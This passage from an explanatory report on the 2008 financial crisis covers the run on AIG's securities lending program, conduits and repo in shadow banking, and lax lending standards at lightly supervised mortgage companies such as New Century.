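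State rules still required the insurers to hold 102% collateral, so the parent company made up the difference. It had put in $3.3 billion by the end of August 2008, including money to cover losses on securities the program had sold. The Congressional Oversight Panel reports that borrowers also shortened their loans, in some cases from 30 or 90 days to three days or overnight, before they left the program.

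Robert Willumstad, who became AIG's chief executive in June 2008, worried more about the bond loans than about the swaps. Unlike a swap customer, a bond borrower could ask for its cash back for any reason, including its own need for money.

Borrowers had a reason to run even though they held AIG's bonds: they could not be sure how quickly they could sell them if AIG went bankrupt, and leaving early avoided that uncertainty. McDonald and Paulson estimate that the borrowers' direct losses in a bankruptcy would have been small. Federal bankruptcy law would have let them sell at once, but it does not apply to insurers. Of the ten states where AIG's life insurers were based, only Texas had adopted a similar rule, and insurers in other states had supplied 42% of the bonds.

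The $5.2 billion that AIG returned on September 15, 2008, was part of a larger run. Between September 12 and 30, borrowers demanded about $24 billion, and nine of the twelve left the program completely. By the end of the month, AIG had used $11.5 billion of its new Federal Reserve credit line to repay the borrowers.

In October the New York Fed offered to replace the borrowers by borrowing up to $37.8 billion of the bonds itself. This gave the insurers cash but left them holding the mortgage securities. In December a new company, Maiden Lane II, paid $20.5 billion for the remaining securities, which had a face value of $39.3 billion. The New York Fed lent the company $19.5 billion, and AIG put in $1 billion to absorb the first losses. The purchase ended the lending program.

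Maiden Lane II eventually earned 16.9% on what it paid. Its typical security did 7 percentage points worse than an index of AAA subprime bonds, probably because AIG had already sold the better ones. By October 2014, 36% of the securities had suffered write-downs, so AIG's managers had been wrong to expect all of them to pay in full. McDonald and Paulson estimate that the government provided at least $58 billion in total to deal with the lending program's problems, including new capital for the insurers.

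### Would the insurers have failed?

The insurers sold some securities at a loss to repay borrowers and had to write down others that they still held. In most states, a commissioner may take over an insurer whose capital falls below a level based on its risks, and must do so if capital falls below 70% of that level.

AIG's life insurers ended 2008 with adequate capital, but only after receiving $19 billion that the rescue made available. McDonald and Paulson subtracted that money from the capital of the eleven largest companies.

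| Company and home state | Share of assets on loan, 2007 | Lending loss, 2008 ($ millions) | Capital at end of 2008 ($ millions) | Capital without the rescue ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG Annuity (Texas) | 39.7% | 7,109 | 3,242 | −2,806 |
| Variable Annuity Life (Texas) | 15.1% | 3,563 | 2,940 | −681 |
| First SunAmerica (New York) | 30.3% | 654 | 550 | −397 |
| American International Life (New York) | 35.1% | 771 | 458 | −343 |
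| American General Life (Texas) | 31.3% | 3,790 | 2,844 | −240 |
| AIG Life (Delaware) | 23.6% | 870 | 465 | −214 |
| American General Life and Accident (Tennessee) | 33.9% | 977 | 594 | −192 |
| United States Life (New York) | 25.1% | 395 | 305 | −151 |
| AIG SunAmerica Life (Arizona) | 6.1% | 425 | 1,317 | 1,036 |
| American Life (Delaware) | 4.5% | 470 | 4,332 | 3,365 |
| SunAmerica Life (Arizona) | 27.1% | 2,281 | 4,805 | 3,439 |

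Eight of the eleven insurers would have had negative capital, but Dinallo, the New York insurance superintendent, maintained that all the life insurers would have stayed solvent. In Dinallo (2009), *Testimony to the United States Senate*, he called AIG's insurance companies "the bars of gold in the mess that AIG has become." He believed that the swap unit had caused the run, and that without it the states would have wound down the lending program at a manageable cost.

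The two sides were partly answering different questions. Dinallo also gave the Senate a calculation, which Peirce reproduces. It takes the insurers' capital at the end of 2007, subtracts the lending losses and adds the money AIG paid in before the rescue.

| $ billions | Three New York companies | All eleven companies |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at end of 2007 | 1.68 | 27.08 |
| Lending losses in 2008 | −1.82 | −21.31 |
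| Paid in by AIG before the rescue | 0.72 | 5.39 |
| Remaining capital, Dinallo's method | 0.58 | 11.16 |
| Remaining capital, McDonald and Paulson's method | −0.89 | 2.82 |

Dinallo's method leaves out everything else that happened to the insurers' capital in 2008. American Life, for example, had about 31% of its capital in AIG shares at the end of 2007, and those shares then lost nearly all their value. His figures support the claim that lending losses alone would not have bankrupted the insurers as a group, but they do not show that each company could have survived 2008 without federal money.

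Even by McDonald and Paulson's figures, the eleven companies together had $2.8 billion left. But a commissioner in Delaware or Arizona would have had to let a healthy insurer send its capital to a failing one in Texas. Dinallo also counted on help from the parent company. The Congressional Oversight Panel called this "a big assumption," because the parent needed the same money for the swaps. New York's department later told the panel that the insurers could have managed without the parent.

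Nobody can test how AIG would have fared in September 2008 without the swap unit. David Merkel, an actuary who had worked for AIG, studied the insurers' filings and took a view between the two positions. He thought that with no swap unit and no rescue, some of the life and mortgage insurers would have failed, but AIG as a whole would probably have survived.

### What the state commissioners knew

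Dinallo's *Testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010) dates the states' first discussions with AIG about the program to July 2006. The talks began with how the insurers reported the loans and calculated their capital, and the regulators learned from them how the program worked. In 2007 the regulators asked AIG to wind it down. They also insisted that the parent guarantee the insurers against losses from sales, and the guarantee rose from $500 million in the fall of 2007 to $5 billion in June 2008. By September 12, 2008, the American part of the program had shrunk from about $76 billion to $58 billion.

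Other accounts give the commissioners less credit. Peirce cites a GAO finding that the regulators had identified no losses before mid-2007, and that Texas, the lead regulator for life insurance, had reviewed the program without major concerns. Texas raised the matter with AIG in October 2007, after an examination that began in December 2006. Lewis did not remember the regulators playing any part in shrinking the program. AIG's chief financial officer told the Congressional Oversight Panel that the main aim had been to reduce the program's size relative to the company's balance sheet. The panel saw little evidence that the share of the cash invested in mortgage securities had fallen much, although those investments were the greater danger.

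No written order exists to settle the matter. Dinallo said that insurers usually comply without one, and that a public order could have started the run the regulators feared. That is a reasonable argument for discretion, but it leaves outsiders unable to check how firmly the regulators acted. The program peaked in October 2007, whatever the regulators asked for that year.

AIG's structure for the program made it harder to supervise. The sister company that pooled the bonds was not a licensed insurer. No single state commissioner was responsible for the whole American pool, and New York's three companies had supplied only about 8% of it. The rules did not require detailed disclosure, and one of the insurers left the borrowers' cash off its balance sheet because the lending agent held it. The Office of Thrift Supervision generally left the states to supervise the insurers.

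Dinallo gave two answers on whether this was a regulatory gap. In a June 2010 interview summarized in *Memorandum for the Record* (Noonan, 2010), Dinallo included the pooling of the program among the gaps AIG had used. In his July testimony, he denied that it was a gap because AIG could have had each insurer take the same risks separately. He added that the securities had the AAA ratings the rules required, and that regulators had trusted those ratings like almost everyone else. Both answers can be partly right, since separate programs might have lost just as much, but each commissioner would have had a whole program to examine instead of a share in one.

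Senators were unconvinced when Dinallo defended state regulation in March 2009. PropertyCasualty360's *Senators Rip State, Federal Regulators Over AIG Mess* (2009) reported that one accused him of failing to properly monitor the life insurers' securities dealings. Peirce cites the securities lending program as evidence that heavily regulated companies can also get into serious trouble, and concludes that AIG did not need another regulator.

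Under pressure, New York was willing to relax its limits on transfers from the insurers to the parent. On September 15 the governor announced a plan to let AIG take about $20 billion of easily sold assets from its property insurers in exchange for ones that were harder to sell, including its life insurance businesses. Dinallo stressed that the plan was only a proposal, with conditions to protect policyholders. Peirce objects that it could have passed the lending losses on to the property insurers. The federal rescue made the plan unnecessary.

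### New rules and later runs

New York's insurance regulator warned insurers about the risks of securities lending in July 2008, two months before the run. After the rescue, it questioned every life insurer licensed in the state and found that almost all had modest programs with conservative investments. The national association of state insurance commissioners adopted stricter disclosure rules, and by March 2009 New York was drafting guidelines on the size and scope of lending programs. Disclosure makes a program like AIG's easier to see but does not stop an insurer from funding long-term securities with one-month loans.

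Other insurers also used bond lending this way. *Securities Lending as Wholesale Funding* (Foley-Fisher, Narajabad and Verani, 2016) matched American life insurers' bond loans and investments with data on the whole lending market. Insurers that put more of the cash they received from borrowers into assets that were hard to sell were also more likely to lend a given bond, even after accounting for demand for that bond. This suggests that some insurers lend bonds mainly to raise money for longer-term investments.

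The same economists also studied a run on life insurers that began a year before AIG's rescue and did not involve bond lending. In the summer of 2007, institutional investors withdrew $18 billion from securities that they could hand back to the insurers before they were due. It is hard to tell whether investors in a run are reacting to bad news or to each other. To separate the two, Foley-Fisher, Narajabad and Verani (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Runs*, used differences in the insurers' existing debts that were unrelated to the news but changed how much each investor stood to lose if others left first. They attributed at least 40% of the run, or about $7 billion, to investors' expectations of each other, the mechanism in Diamond's example of a bank run.

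Life insurers have recently been borrowing more through bond lending. The Federal Reserve's *Life Insurance Companies, General Accounts; Securities Lending; Liability, Transactions* shows that the amount they owed under such loans fell by $12.8 billion in 2022, then rose by $4.9 billion in 2024 and $13.1 billion in 2025.

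## How did banking grow up outside banks, and why did it run in 2007 and 2008?

AIG's bond lending funded long-term investments with short-term money that deposit insurance didn't cover. By 2007, a large part of American lending relied on such money. Its providers began to withdraw it in August 2007, more than a year before AIG's rescue, and the run ended only after the government had stepped in at every stage of this lending.

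### From the homeowner to the money market fund

A traditional bank takes deposits, makes a mortgage loan and keeps the loan until the borrower repays. Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues (2010), in *Shadow Banking*, describe how a chain of firms came to divide up this work. A subprime mortgage might go through seven steps:

1. A finance company lends to the homeowner. It raises the money partly by selling commercial paper, a short-term IOU that investors buy.
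2. A conduit, a legal entity that exists only to hold assets, buys the loan and stores it with others. It pays by selling commercial paper of its own, backed by the loans.
3. A securities dealer pools the loans and issues bonds in layers.
4. The dealer holds some of these bonds for a time and borrows against them.
5. The dealer combines layers from many pools into a CDO.
6. Another conduit, a hedge fund or a similar vehicle buys the finished securities, again largely with borrowed money.
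7. A money market fund buys the short-term debt that firms issued at the earlier steps.

A money market fund invests savers' cash in short-term, highly rated debt and promises that a $1 share will stay worth $1. Savers can withdraw their money on any day, so the shares resemble bank deposits, and the chain as a whole has the same mismatch as a bank.

Good loans needed fewer steps than poor ones. A lender could sell a pool of sound car loans to a conduit, and a money market fund could buy the conduit's commercial paper directly. Poor mortgages needed the whole chain, because the debt had to look much safer before a money market fund could hold it.

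Many of those who supplied the cash were companies, pension funds and local governments, whose balances were far too large for deposit insurance to cover. Gorton and Metrick (2010) argue in *Regulating the Shadow Banking System* that legal and regulatory changes also helped by favoring money market funds over bank deposits, letting banks move loans off their books through securitization, and giving special bankruptcy protection to lenders who took securities as collateral. Pozsar and colleagues add that some of the growth had nothing to do with avoiding rules. Specialized finance companies served customers that banks turned away, such as airlines with low credit ratings.

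By their count, shadow banks owed nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, while ordinary banks owed around $14 trillion. But the shadow banking figure counts the same money several times. If a conduit sells $100 of commercial paper to a money market fund to buy $100 of mortgage bonds, the bonds, the paper and the fund's shares add $300 to the total, although homeowners have borrowed only $100. The figure also includes the debts and guaranteed securities of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. IMF staff cited an estimate of $10 trillion, less than half as large, so it is safer to say shadow banking was comparable in size to ordinary banking than to say it was bigger.

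### Conduits and the banks behind them

In July 2007 conduits had about $1.3 trillion of commercial paper outstanding, twice as much as in January 2004. There were $940 billion of U.S. Treasury bills outstanding. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013), the most detailed study of conduits, uses data on almost all of them. A typical conduit held assets that matured in three to five years and funded them with paper due within 30 days, so it had to keep selling new paper to repay the old.

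Commercial banks had set up the conduits that issued about three quarters of this paper. Citigroup's conduits owed $93 billion at the start of 2007, slightly more than the bank's regulatory capital. The Dutch bank ABN Amro's conduits owed $69 billion, more than twice its capital.

Investors thought the paper was safe because almost every sponsor had promised to repay it if the conduit could not. The promises came in four forms.

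| Guarantee | What the sponsor promised | Paper outstanding, July 2007 | Share that had defaulted by the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | To repay whatever happened to the assets | $204 billion | None |
| Liquidity | To repay unless the assets were already in default | $844 billion | None |
| Extendible notes | The same, but the conduit could first delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | $243 billion | 7.4% |
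| Structured investment vehicle (SIV) | Much the same as a liquidity guarantee, but the vehicle also had longer-term debt with no guarantee | $104 billion | 16.6% |

The exception in a liquidity guarantee left investors with less risk from bad loans than it might seem. Banks defined default so that it would come late, for example when a rating fell below investment grade or when missed payments passed a set level. Such changes usually take months, and half of the paper outstanding was due within 28 days. Investors who saw trouble coming could therefore refuse to buy new paper and collect from the bank before the assets were officially in default.

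But bank regulators treated the two guarantees very differently. The table shows the capital a bank needed for $100 of ordinary loans, at the basic requirement of 8%.

| Where the loans were | Capital required |
|---|---|
| On the bank's own books | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, United States before the 2004 rule | Nothing |
| The same, United States under the 2004 rule | $0.80 |
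| The same, European banks using the standard Basel II method | $1.60 |

Sponsors usually also guaranteed 5% to 10% of a conduit's assets in full, which would add 40 to 80 cents to the capital required for each $100. The saving was still large enough to explain why the business existed. Acharya and colleagues estimate that a bank earned about 10 cents a year on each $100 in a conduit, and that $8 of owners' money cost about 40 cents a year more than $8 of short-term debt. Under the full capital requirement, the bank would therefore have lost about 30 cents a year. The 10-cent figure comes from only two banks that reported their conduit income separately, but it would have to be four times as high for conduits to break even under that requirement.

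The lighter treatment nearly ended after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debts in similar entities, went bankrupt in 2001. The body that sets American accounting standards moved to put conduits back on banks' balance sheets, and the market stopped growing. In July 2004 the four federal banking agencies decided that banks could permanently leave the conduits' assets out of their risk-based capital calculations and instead hold a small amount of capital against their liquidity guarantees.

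American banks also had to meet a simpler test that compared capital with total assets. They got around it by selling outside investors a note that absorbed a conduit's expected losses, which by one estimate were about 10 cents per $100 of assets. The accounting rules then let the banks leave the conduit off their books, even though their guarantees still covered any larger loss. From September 2004 to July 2007, the paper that commercial banks backed with liquidity guarantees grew from $500 billion to $900 billion.

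Spain and Portugal required banks to hold the same capital against assets in a conduit as against assets on their own books, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but there is similar evidence from 126 large American and European banks. Those with less of their owners' money relative to total assets had more commercial paper under liquidity guarantees. Acharya and colleagues found no such link for credit guarantees, which carried nearly the same risk but did not reduce the capital a bank had to hold.

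### August 2007

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Within a day, the overnight rate that conduits paid jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the rate banks charged each other. Money market funds and other investors stopped renewing the conduits' paper. The amount outstanding fell to $833 billion by December, and the investors who kept lending did so for shorter periods.

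Daniel Covitz, Nellie Liang and Gustavo Suarez traced this panic, and later studies rely on their work for its timing. Short-term funding shrank first in the conduit market, months before it shrank in other markets. The run was selective. Acharya and colleagues compared conduits in the four months before and after August 9. Commercial paper from SIVs and from conduits with extendible notes fell by roughly half relative to paper with liquidity guarantees, while paper with credit guarantees and paper with liquidity guarantees held up about equally well. Investors regarded a liquidity guarantee as a full promise from the bank, which is how the capital rules should have treated it.

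They were right to do so. Banks repaid every investor who had a credit or liquidity guarantee, and only 2.5% of all conduit paper had defaulted by the end of 2008. No public data show how much the conduits' assets lost, so Acharya and colleagues assumed losses of 5% and 15%.

| Assumed loss on the assets | Borne by sponsors | Borne by investors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $68 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 15% | $204 billion | $5.2 billion |

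On either assumption, investors bore about one fortieth of the loss. The total losses are much less certain. State Street, an American bank that took back its conduits' assets, reported a loss that implies a rate of nearly 23%. But even a 5% loss, or $5 on $100 of assets, is more than six times the 80 cents of capital that the 2004 rule required. A 15% loss on its conduits' assets would have cost ABN Amro about a third of its capital.

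### Shadow banking inside banks

The losses came back to the banks because banking groups still ran or guaranteed much of the chain. Pozsar and colleagues describe a large American banking group in which the bank made the loans and a conduit held them with the bank's guarantee. The group's securities dealer turned the loans into bonds, and its asset manager might run the SIV that bought them. Only the bank had deposit insurance and could borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency, but the whole group depended on the chain continuing to work.

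Investment banks that owned no large commercial bank had a similar chain, but they usually paid others to store their loans. A conduit needed a guarantor that could produce a lot of cash quickly, usually a big bank. Insurers guaranteed other parts of the chain, as AIG did with its swaps on CDOs. *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2013), the published version of the study, compares these private guarantees to the deposit insurance and emergency loans that protect ordinary banks. The guarantors had set aside too little cash and capital because they had underestimated how far different securities would fall together, as had the rating agencies and regulators.

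The legal line between banks and shadow banks was therefore a poor guide to who would bear a loss. A bank had to hold almost no capital against the assets in a conduit, even though money market funds bought the conduit's paper mainly because of the bank's promise.

### Repo and haircuts

Investment banks also raised large amounts of short-term money through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a dealer sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back at a slightly higher price, often the next day. This amounts to a loan with the bond as collateral. If the dealer fails, the lender can sell the bond without waiting for a bankruptcy court.

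The lender usually provides less cash than the bond is worth, and the difference is called the haircut. Suppose a dealer has $5 of its own money to put into bonds.

| Haircut | Loan against $100 of bonds | Bonds the dealer can hold with $5 of its own |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $95 | $100 |
| 10% | $90 | $50 |
| 20% | $80 | $25 |
| 50% | $50 | $10 |

If the haircut rises from 5% to 20% when the loan comes up for renewal, the dealer has to find another $15 or sell three quarters of its bonds. The lender is still willing to lend, but the effect on the dealer is much like the effect of a large withdrawal on a bank. When many dealers sell similar bonds, prices fall, which gives lenders reason to raise haircuts again.

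The largest investment banks funded about half of their assets this way. Gorton and Metrick (2012), in *Securitized banking and the run on repo*, argue that the panic of 2007 and 2008 was above all a run on repo. They found that the average haircut dealers applied to nine kinds of securities rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. But haircuts varied widely by type of security. In 2008 they averaged less than 1% on investment-grade corporate bonds, 9.5% on highly rated bonds backed by car loans, credit cards and student loans, 53.5% on CDOs rated AA or AAA, and 68% on a group that included all subprime securities.

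Gorton and Metrick's data also help to explain how a housing problem spread to debt that had nothing to do with housing. In early 2007 AAA bonds backed by credit card debt paid slightly less than the standard rate on loans between banks. At the worst point of the crisis they paid 5.5 percentage points more than that rate. These increases followed a measure of banks' fear of lending to each other much more closely than they followed the price of subprime bonds. Gorton and Metrick suggest that lenders worried that a dealer might fail and leave them with collateral they could not easily sell. They present this as a correlation because they could not isolate the cause.

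Haircuts show the terms of repo loans, but not how much money left the market. Gorton and Metrick give the example of a $10 trillion repo market, where an average haircut of 20% would leave banks $2 trillion short, but they concede that nobody knows the market's exact size. Their average also gives each kind of security equal weight, regardless of how much dealers borrowed against it.

### How much did repo matter?

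In *Sizing Up Repo*, Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014) instead measured the amounts lent, using data on repo loans from money market funds and securities lenders. Before the crisis, these loans financed only about 4% of the securities that private firms had created from mortgages and other loans, while conduits' commercial paper financed 23%.

Between mid-2007 and mid-2009, short-term funding for such securities fell by $1.4 trillion. Conduit paper accounted for $662 billion of the decline and repo for $182 billion. Most of the remaining decline came from money market funds and securities lenders that had owned the securities directly, as AIG's lending program had. Repo against these securities kept growing until the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008.

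Krishnamurthy and colleagues accept that there was a run on repo. Repo loans against these securities fell from $196 billion to about $14 billion. A few firms, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup, had relied heavily on these loans. The dealers that depended most on this funding later borrowed the most from the Federal Reserve's emergency programs. Other problems, such as the loss of clients or collateral calls on other contracts, may also have weakened them.

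The study covers only part of the market. Money market funds usually lend through a clearing bank that looks after the collateral. Dealers and hedge funds mostly lend to each other directly, and nobody kept full records of those loans. *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response* (Gorton, Laarits and Metrick, 2018), a reply to the study, cites a 2004 industry survey that found direct lending was about three times as large as lending through clearing banks. Gorton, Laarits and Metrick looked for traces of a run on direct lending in the collateral that banks and dealers brought to three Federal Reserve programs. When private haircuts on a type of security rose, borrowers tended to take more of that security to the Federal Reserve.

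This is good evidence that private lenders were pulling back from particular securities, but it does not show how much funding disappeared. Direct repo also mostly moved cash among dealers and hedge funds after that cash had entered the system elsewhere. On the available figures, securitized debt lost far more outside money through the collapse of conduit paper than through the decline in repo. Repo mattered more in determining which dealers ran out of cash, and a few of those dealers were large enough to endanger everyone else.

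### The run reaches savers

Lehman Brothers borrowed tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in short-term repo markets every day. Its bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, spread the run to savers in money market funds. One such fund, the Reserve Primary Fund, had more than $60 billion and owned $785 million of Lehman's debt. Even if that debt were worthless, the loss would be little more than 1% of the fund.

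A small loss can start a run on a money market fund if the fund pays $1 a share to everyone who leaves early. For example, if a fund with 100 shares at $1 each loses $1.25, and the holders of 50 shares then leave at $1 each, only $48.75 remains for the other 50, or 97.5 cents a share. On September 16, 2008, the day of AIG's rescue, the Reserve Primary Fund announced that its shares were worth 97 cents. Investors then began to pull cash out of other money market funds, which were among the main buyers of commercial paper and the main lenders in repo.

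The Treasury responded by temporarily guaranteeing money market funds, much as the government already insured bank deposits. The Federal Reserve had begun its own emergency programs in December 2007 and expanded them after Lehman failed. Together, these measures covered every part of the chain from the first loan to the money market fund.

| Part of the chain | Public support |
|---|---|
| Commercial paper of lenders and conduits | Loans to issuers through the Commercial Paper Funding Facility |
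| New bonds backed by loans | Loans to investors through the Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility |
| Bonds held by dealers | Treasury securities lent in exchange for riskier ones; nearly $250 billion in September 2008 |
| AIG's swaps on CDOs | Maiden Lane III |
| Securities that banks took back from conduits and SIVs | Loans to banks through the Term Auction Facility; nearly $500 billion at the peak in 2009 |
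| Dealers' repo borrowing | Overnight loans through the Primary Dealer Credit Facility; over $150 billion at the peak in September 2008 |
| Money market funds | The Treasury's guarantee, with $50 billion behind it, and a Federal Reserve lending program |

Pozsar and colleagues credit this support with stopping the run, because it replaced the private guarantees that investors no longer trusted. Shadow banks' debts still shrank by about $5 trillion. The debts of ordinary banks, whose depositors had been insured from the start, kept growing throughout the crisis.

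## Did lightly supervised mortgage lenders make worse loans?

The chain from homeowner to money market fund began with a lender, which about half the time was a mortgage company rather than a bank. Mortgage companies took no deposits, so they needed no bank charter. In 2006 they made $1.35 trillion of home loans, while banks made $1.12 trillion, according to *Mortgage Companies and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Demyanyk and Loutskina, 2012). Their loans defaulted more often than banks' loans. It is hard to say whether light supervision was the reason, because mortgage companies also served weaker borrowers, made riskier kinds of loans and sold more of their loans.

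### Who lent, and who examined them

In federal data on home lending, a first mortgage is "higher-priced" if its interest rate was at least three percentage points above a benchmark. This is a rough measure of subprime lending. The table lists the shares from the Minneapolis Fed's *Higher-Priced Lending by Institution Type, 2005–2006* alongside the supervisor of each kind of lender.

| Lender | Share of all higher-priced loans, 2005 | Share, 2006 | Higher-priced part of its own lending, 2006 | Routine examiner |
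|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mortgage company | 52% | 46% | 42% | No federal one; state licensing |
| Bank or other deposit taker | 23% | 29% | 19% | Federal bank supervisors |
| Mortgage company owned by a bank | 13% | 12% | 23% | The bank's supervisor |
| Mortgage company owned by a bank's parent | 12% | 13% | 38% | None for consumer law |

Banks and their affiliates therefore made about half of these loans. The banking group HSBC, for example, bought the subprime lender Household in 2003 and by 2006 had made it the largest in the business.

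Many borrowers went to a mortgage broker instead of dealing directly with these firms. The broker found them a lender and earned a fee when the loan closed. Brokers accounted for 59.3% of the $665 billion of subprime loans made in 2005, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Brokers Flex Their Muscle in 2005, Powering Record Subprime Year*.

### The power the Federal Reserve left unused

Bank examiners reviewed how a bank trained its loan officers. They also sampled its loans, including those it had sold, to see whether it had verified that borrowers could repay. Between 2003 and 2007 the Federal Reserve took at least 22 enforcement actions against banks for persistent violations of consumer rules. Demyanyk and Loutskina know of only one against a mortgage company in a bank group, a $70 million penalty on Citigroup's subsidiary CitiFinancial.

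This difference was deliberate. In January 1998 the Federal Reserve announced that it would not routinely examine the nonbank subsidiaries of bank groups for compliance with consumer law. It would also refer complaints about them to the Federal Trade Commission instead of investigating them itself, and the commission could punish a lender only after a pattern of complaints had emerged. Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, urged the Federal Reserve to look at these companies, but the policy stayed in place.

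Congress had also given the Federal Reserve powers that covered every mortgage lender, through the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994. One part of the act set binding rules for very expensive loans, but the Federal Reserve found in a 2001 study that these rules covered only 5% of subprime lending. Another part addressed unfair and deceptive lending in general. Under Chairman Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve enforced both parts at banks but never applied the second one broadly.

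Accounts differ on how much authority the Federal Reserve had to examine these subsidiaries. Demyanyk and Loutskina write that supervisors had no legal authority to examine them for consumer compliance. *The Impact of Reversing Regulatory Arbitrage on Loan Originations* describes the authority as unclear, and reports that the Federal Reserve changed its policy on such examinations between 2007 and 2009. If a policy change was enough to allow the examinations, their earlier absence was largely the Federal Reserve's choice.

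A bank group also had financial reasons to lend through a mortgage company. Banks had to hold capital even against loans they were about to sell. Demyanyk and Loutskina give the example of a bank that makes loans for sale worth half its assets each year and keeps each loan for 90 days. At any time, its unsold loans are worth 12.5% of its assets, so at the basic 8% requirement it needs extra capital equal to 1% of its assets. Loans that qualified for the lower Basel I weight on home mortgages would have required half as much. A group could avoid this requirement by lending through a mortgage company in which it owned 79% or less.

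Bank groups with less capital used mortgage companies more. Among 217 groups between 1992 and 2006, a fall of 2.8 percentage points in the ratio of owners' capital to assets was associated with a rise of about five percentage points in the chance of setting one up. The link disappeared between 2002 and 2004, when accounting changes after Enron's bankruptcy might have forced groups to put these companies back on their books.

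### How standards fell

A careful lender requires proof of income, a down payment, and payments the borrower can afford for the life of the loan. By 2006 many lenders had relaxed all of these requirements. On low-documentation loans, they accepted some or all of what borrowers said about their finances without proof. A buyer might also borrow 80% of the price with one mortgage and the other 20% with a second. The first loan then looked as safe as one with a 20% down payment, but the buyer had put in no money and would owe more than the house was worth if its price fell at all.

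Teaser rates made the first payments look affordable. If the rate on a $200,000, 30-year loan rises from 7% to 10% after two years (both rates are invented), the monthly payment goes from $1,331 to about $1,739. While house prices were rising, borrowers could refinance before the increase. Once prices fell, few lenders would offer them a new loan.

In *Liar's Loan?*, Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014) followed this decline at one large national mortgage bank, using its data on all 721,767 loans it made between January 2004 and February 2008. Low-documentation loans from brokers grew from 39% of its lending in 2004 to 59% in late 2006. The share of loans that fell more than 60 days behind within 18 months rose from 6.7% for loans made in the first half of 2004 to 23.9% for those made in the second half of 2007. Smaller down payments do not explain the rise in late payments up to 2006, because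 the average loan fell from over 70% of the home's value in 2004 and 2005 to 67% in 2006.

Yuliya Demyanyk and Otto Van Hemert had earlier found a similar year-by-year decline in the quality of subprime loans made from 2001 to 2006. Rising house prices had hidden the decline because borrowers in trouble could sell or refinance instead of defaulting.

### New Century

New Century Financial, an independent lender in California, increased its lending from $14 billion in 2002 to $60 billion in 2006. On February 7, 2007, it announced it would have to correct its accounts. It stopped taking loan applications on March 8 and filed for bankruptcy on April 2 (Center for Public Integrity, 2009).

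Michael Missal, the examiner in New Century's bankruptcy, blamed a "brazen obsession with increasing loan originations." The lender let applicants state their income without proof and often relied on deficient home appraisals, according to an NPR report by Kahn (2008). Board members and senior managers told Missal that they judged a loan's quality by whether they could sell it to Wall Street, the Orange County Business Journal reported. In 2004 staff recommended tighter credit standards, but senior managers largely rejected or ignored the advice, according to National Mortgage News' *Probe Faults New Century Management*.

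But a lender that sold a loan still kept some of its risk. Lenders commonly promised to buy back loans that defaulted soon after the sale, and New Century, like the banks that guaranteed conduits, had set aside too little money to keep its promise. Its auditor, KPMG, had allowed it to reduce the reserve. Missal told the magazine CFO (2008) that the problem came to light after Taj Bindra, an executive who had arrived from Washington Mutual in November 2006, asked why the reserve was so low. KPMG denied that its oversight had been lax.

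New Century may not have become more reckless as it approached failure. According to *The risk of relying on reputational capital* (2009), the examiner found no change over time in how the company did business, even though the quality of new subprime loans was visibly falling. But Demyanyk and Loutskina cite research that found New Century responded to worsening conditions by moving aggressively into interest-only loans, on which borrowers at first repay no principal. On either account, its lending depended on house prices continuing to rise.

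### Two lenders in one group

New Century is an example of what a lightly supervised lender could do, but we can't tell from its record how it would have lent under a federal examiner. Demyanyk and Loutskina come closer to answering that by comparing banks with mortgage companies owned by the same parent. Both could sell loans to the same investors, but examiners routinely checked only the banks' loans. The table gives the simple averages for loans made in 2005 and 2006.

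| Lender | Average credit score | Loans with full documentation | Seriously late within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mortgage companies | 655 | 40.6% | 22.3% |
| Mortgage companies in bank groups | 696 | 40.1% | 10.6% |
| Banks in the same groups | 717 | 35.5% | 7.7% |
| Banks without a mortgage company | 709 | 45.2% | 9.6% |

Independent mortgage companies had by far the worst results, but they also had the weakest borrowers. Within bank groups, the default rate was 2.9 percentage points higher on the mortgage companies' loans than on the banks' loans. The gap grew to 5.6 points after Demyanyk and Loutskina adjusted for the borrower, the loan, the local market and changes in house prices. The average default rate was 9%.

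Adjusting for weaker borrowers would normally shrink such a gap, so its exact size should be treated with some caution. The researchers could also match only 1.4 million of the groups' 8.9 million loans to the data they needed, and the matched loans were not a random sample. The direction of the result is more secure. In a separate test covering more of the country, groups used their mortgage companies more in neighborhoods with lower credit scores and incomes. This held even where the group had no branches, so the pattern was not just the result of banks steering their best customers to branches. It also held for mortgage companies that carried the parent's name and had its reputation to protect.

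Demyanyk and Loutskina do not claim to know whether mortgage companies attracted riskier borrowers or whether groups set up these companies where such borrowers already lived. Either explanation would be consistent with a group placing its riskiest lending where examiners did not look.

### Brokers and unverified incomes

All the loans in Jiang and colleagues' study came from one lender, so differences in who supervised the lender cannot explain why some loans did much worse than others. Loans from correspondents, brokers with a long-term and often exclusive tie to the lender, were 10.6 percentage points more likely to become delinquent than loans the lender made itself. Loans from other brokers were 3.7 points more likely to become delinquent than those from correspondents.

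Around three quarters of the gap between brokers' loans and the lender's own came from characteristics, such as credit scores, that the lender had on file when it approved the loans. It knew that brokers were bringing it weaker borrowers and accepted them anyway.

Low-documentation loans were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to become delinquent than fully documented ones, and the information lenders recorded explained almost none of that gap. Jiang and colleagues attribute up to half of it to false incomes. They predicted each borrower's income from other information, such as employment, and treated any reported income above the prediction as a sign of exaggeration. Low-documentation borrowers who reported higher incomes defaulted more often, and this excess fully explained that unexpected pattern.

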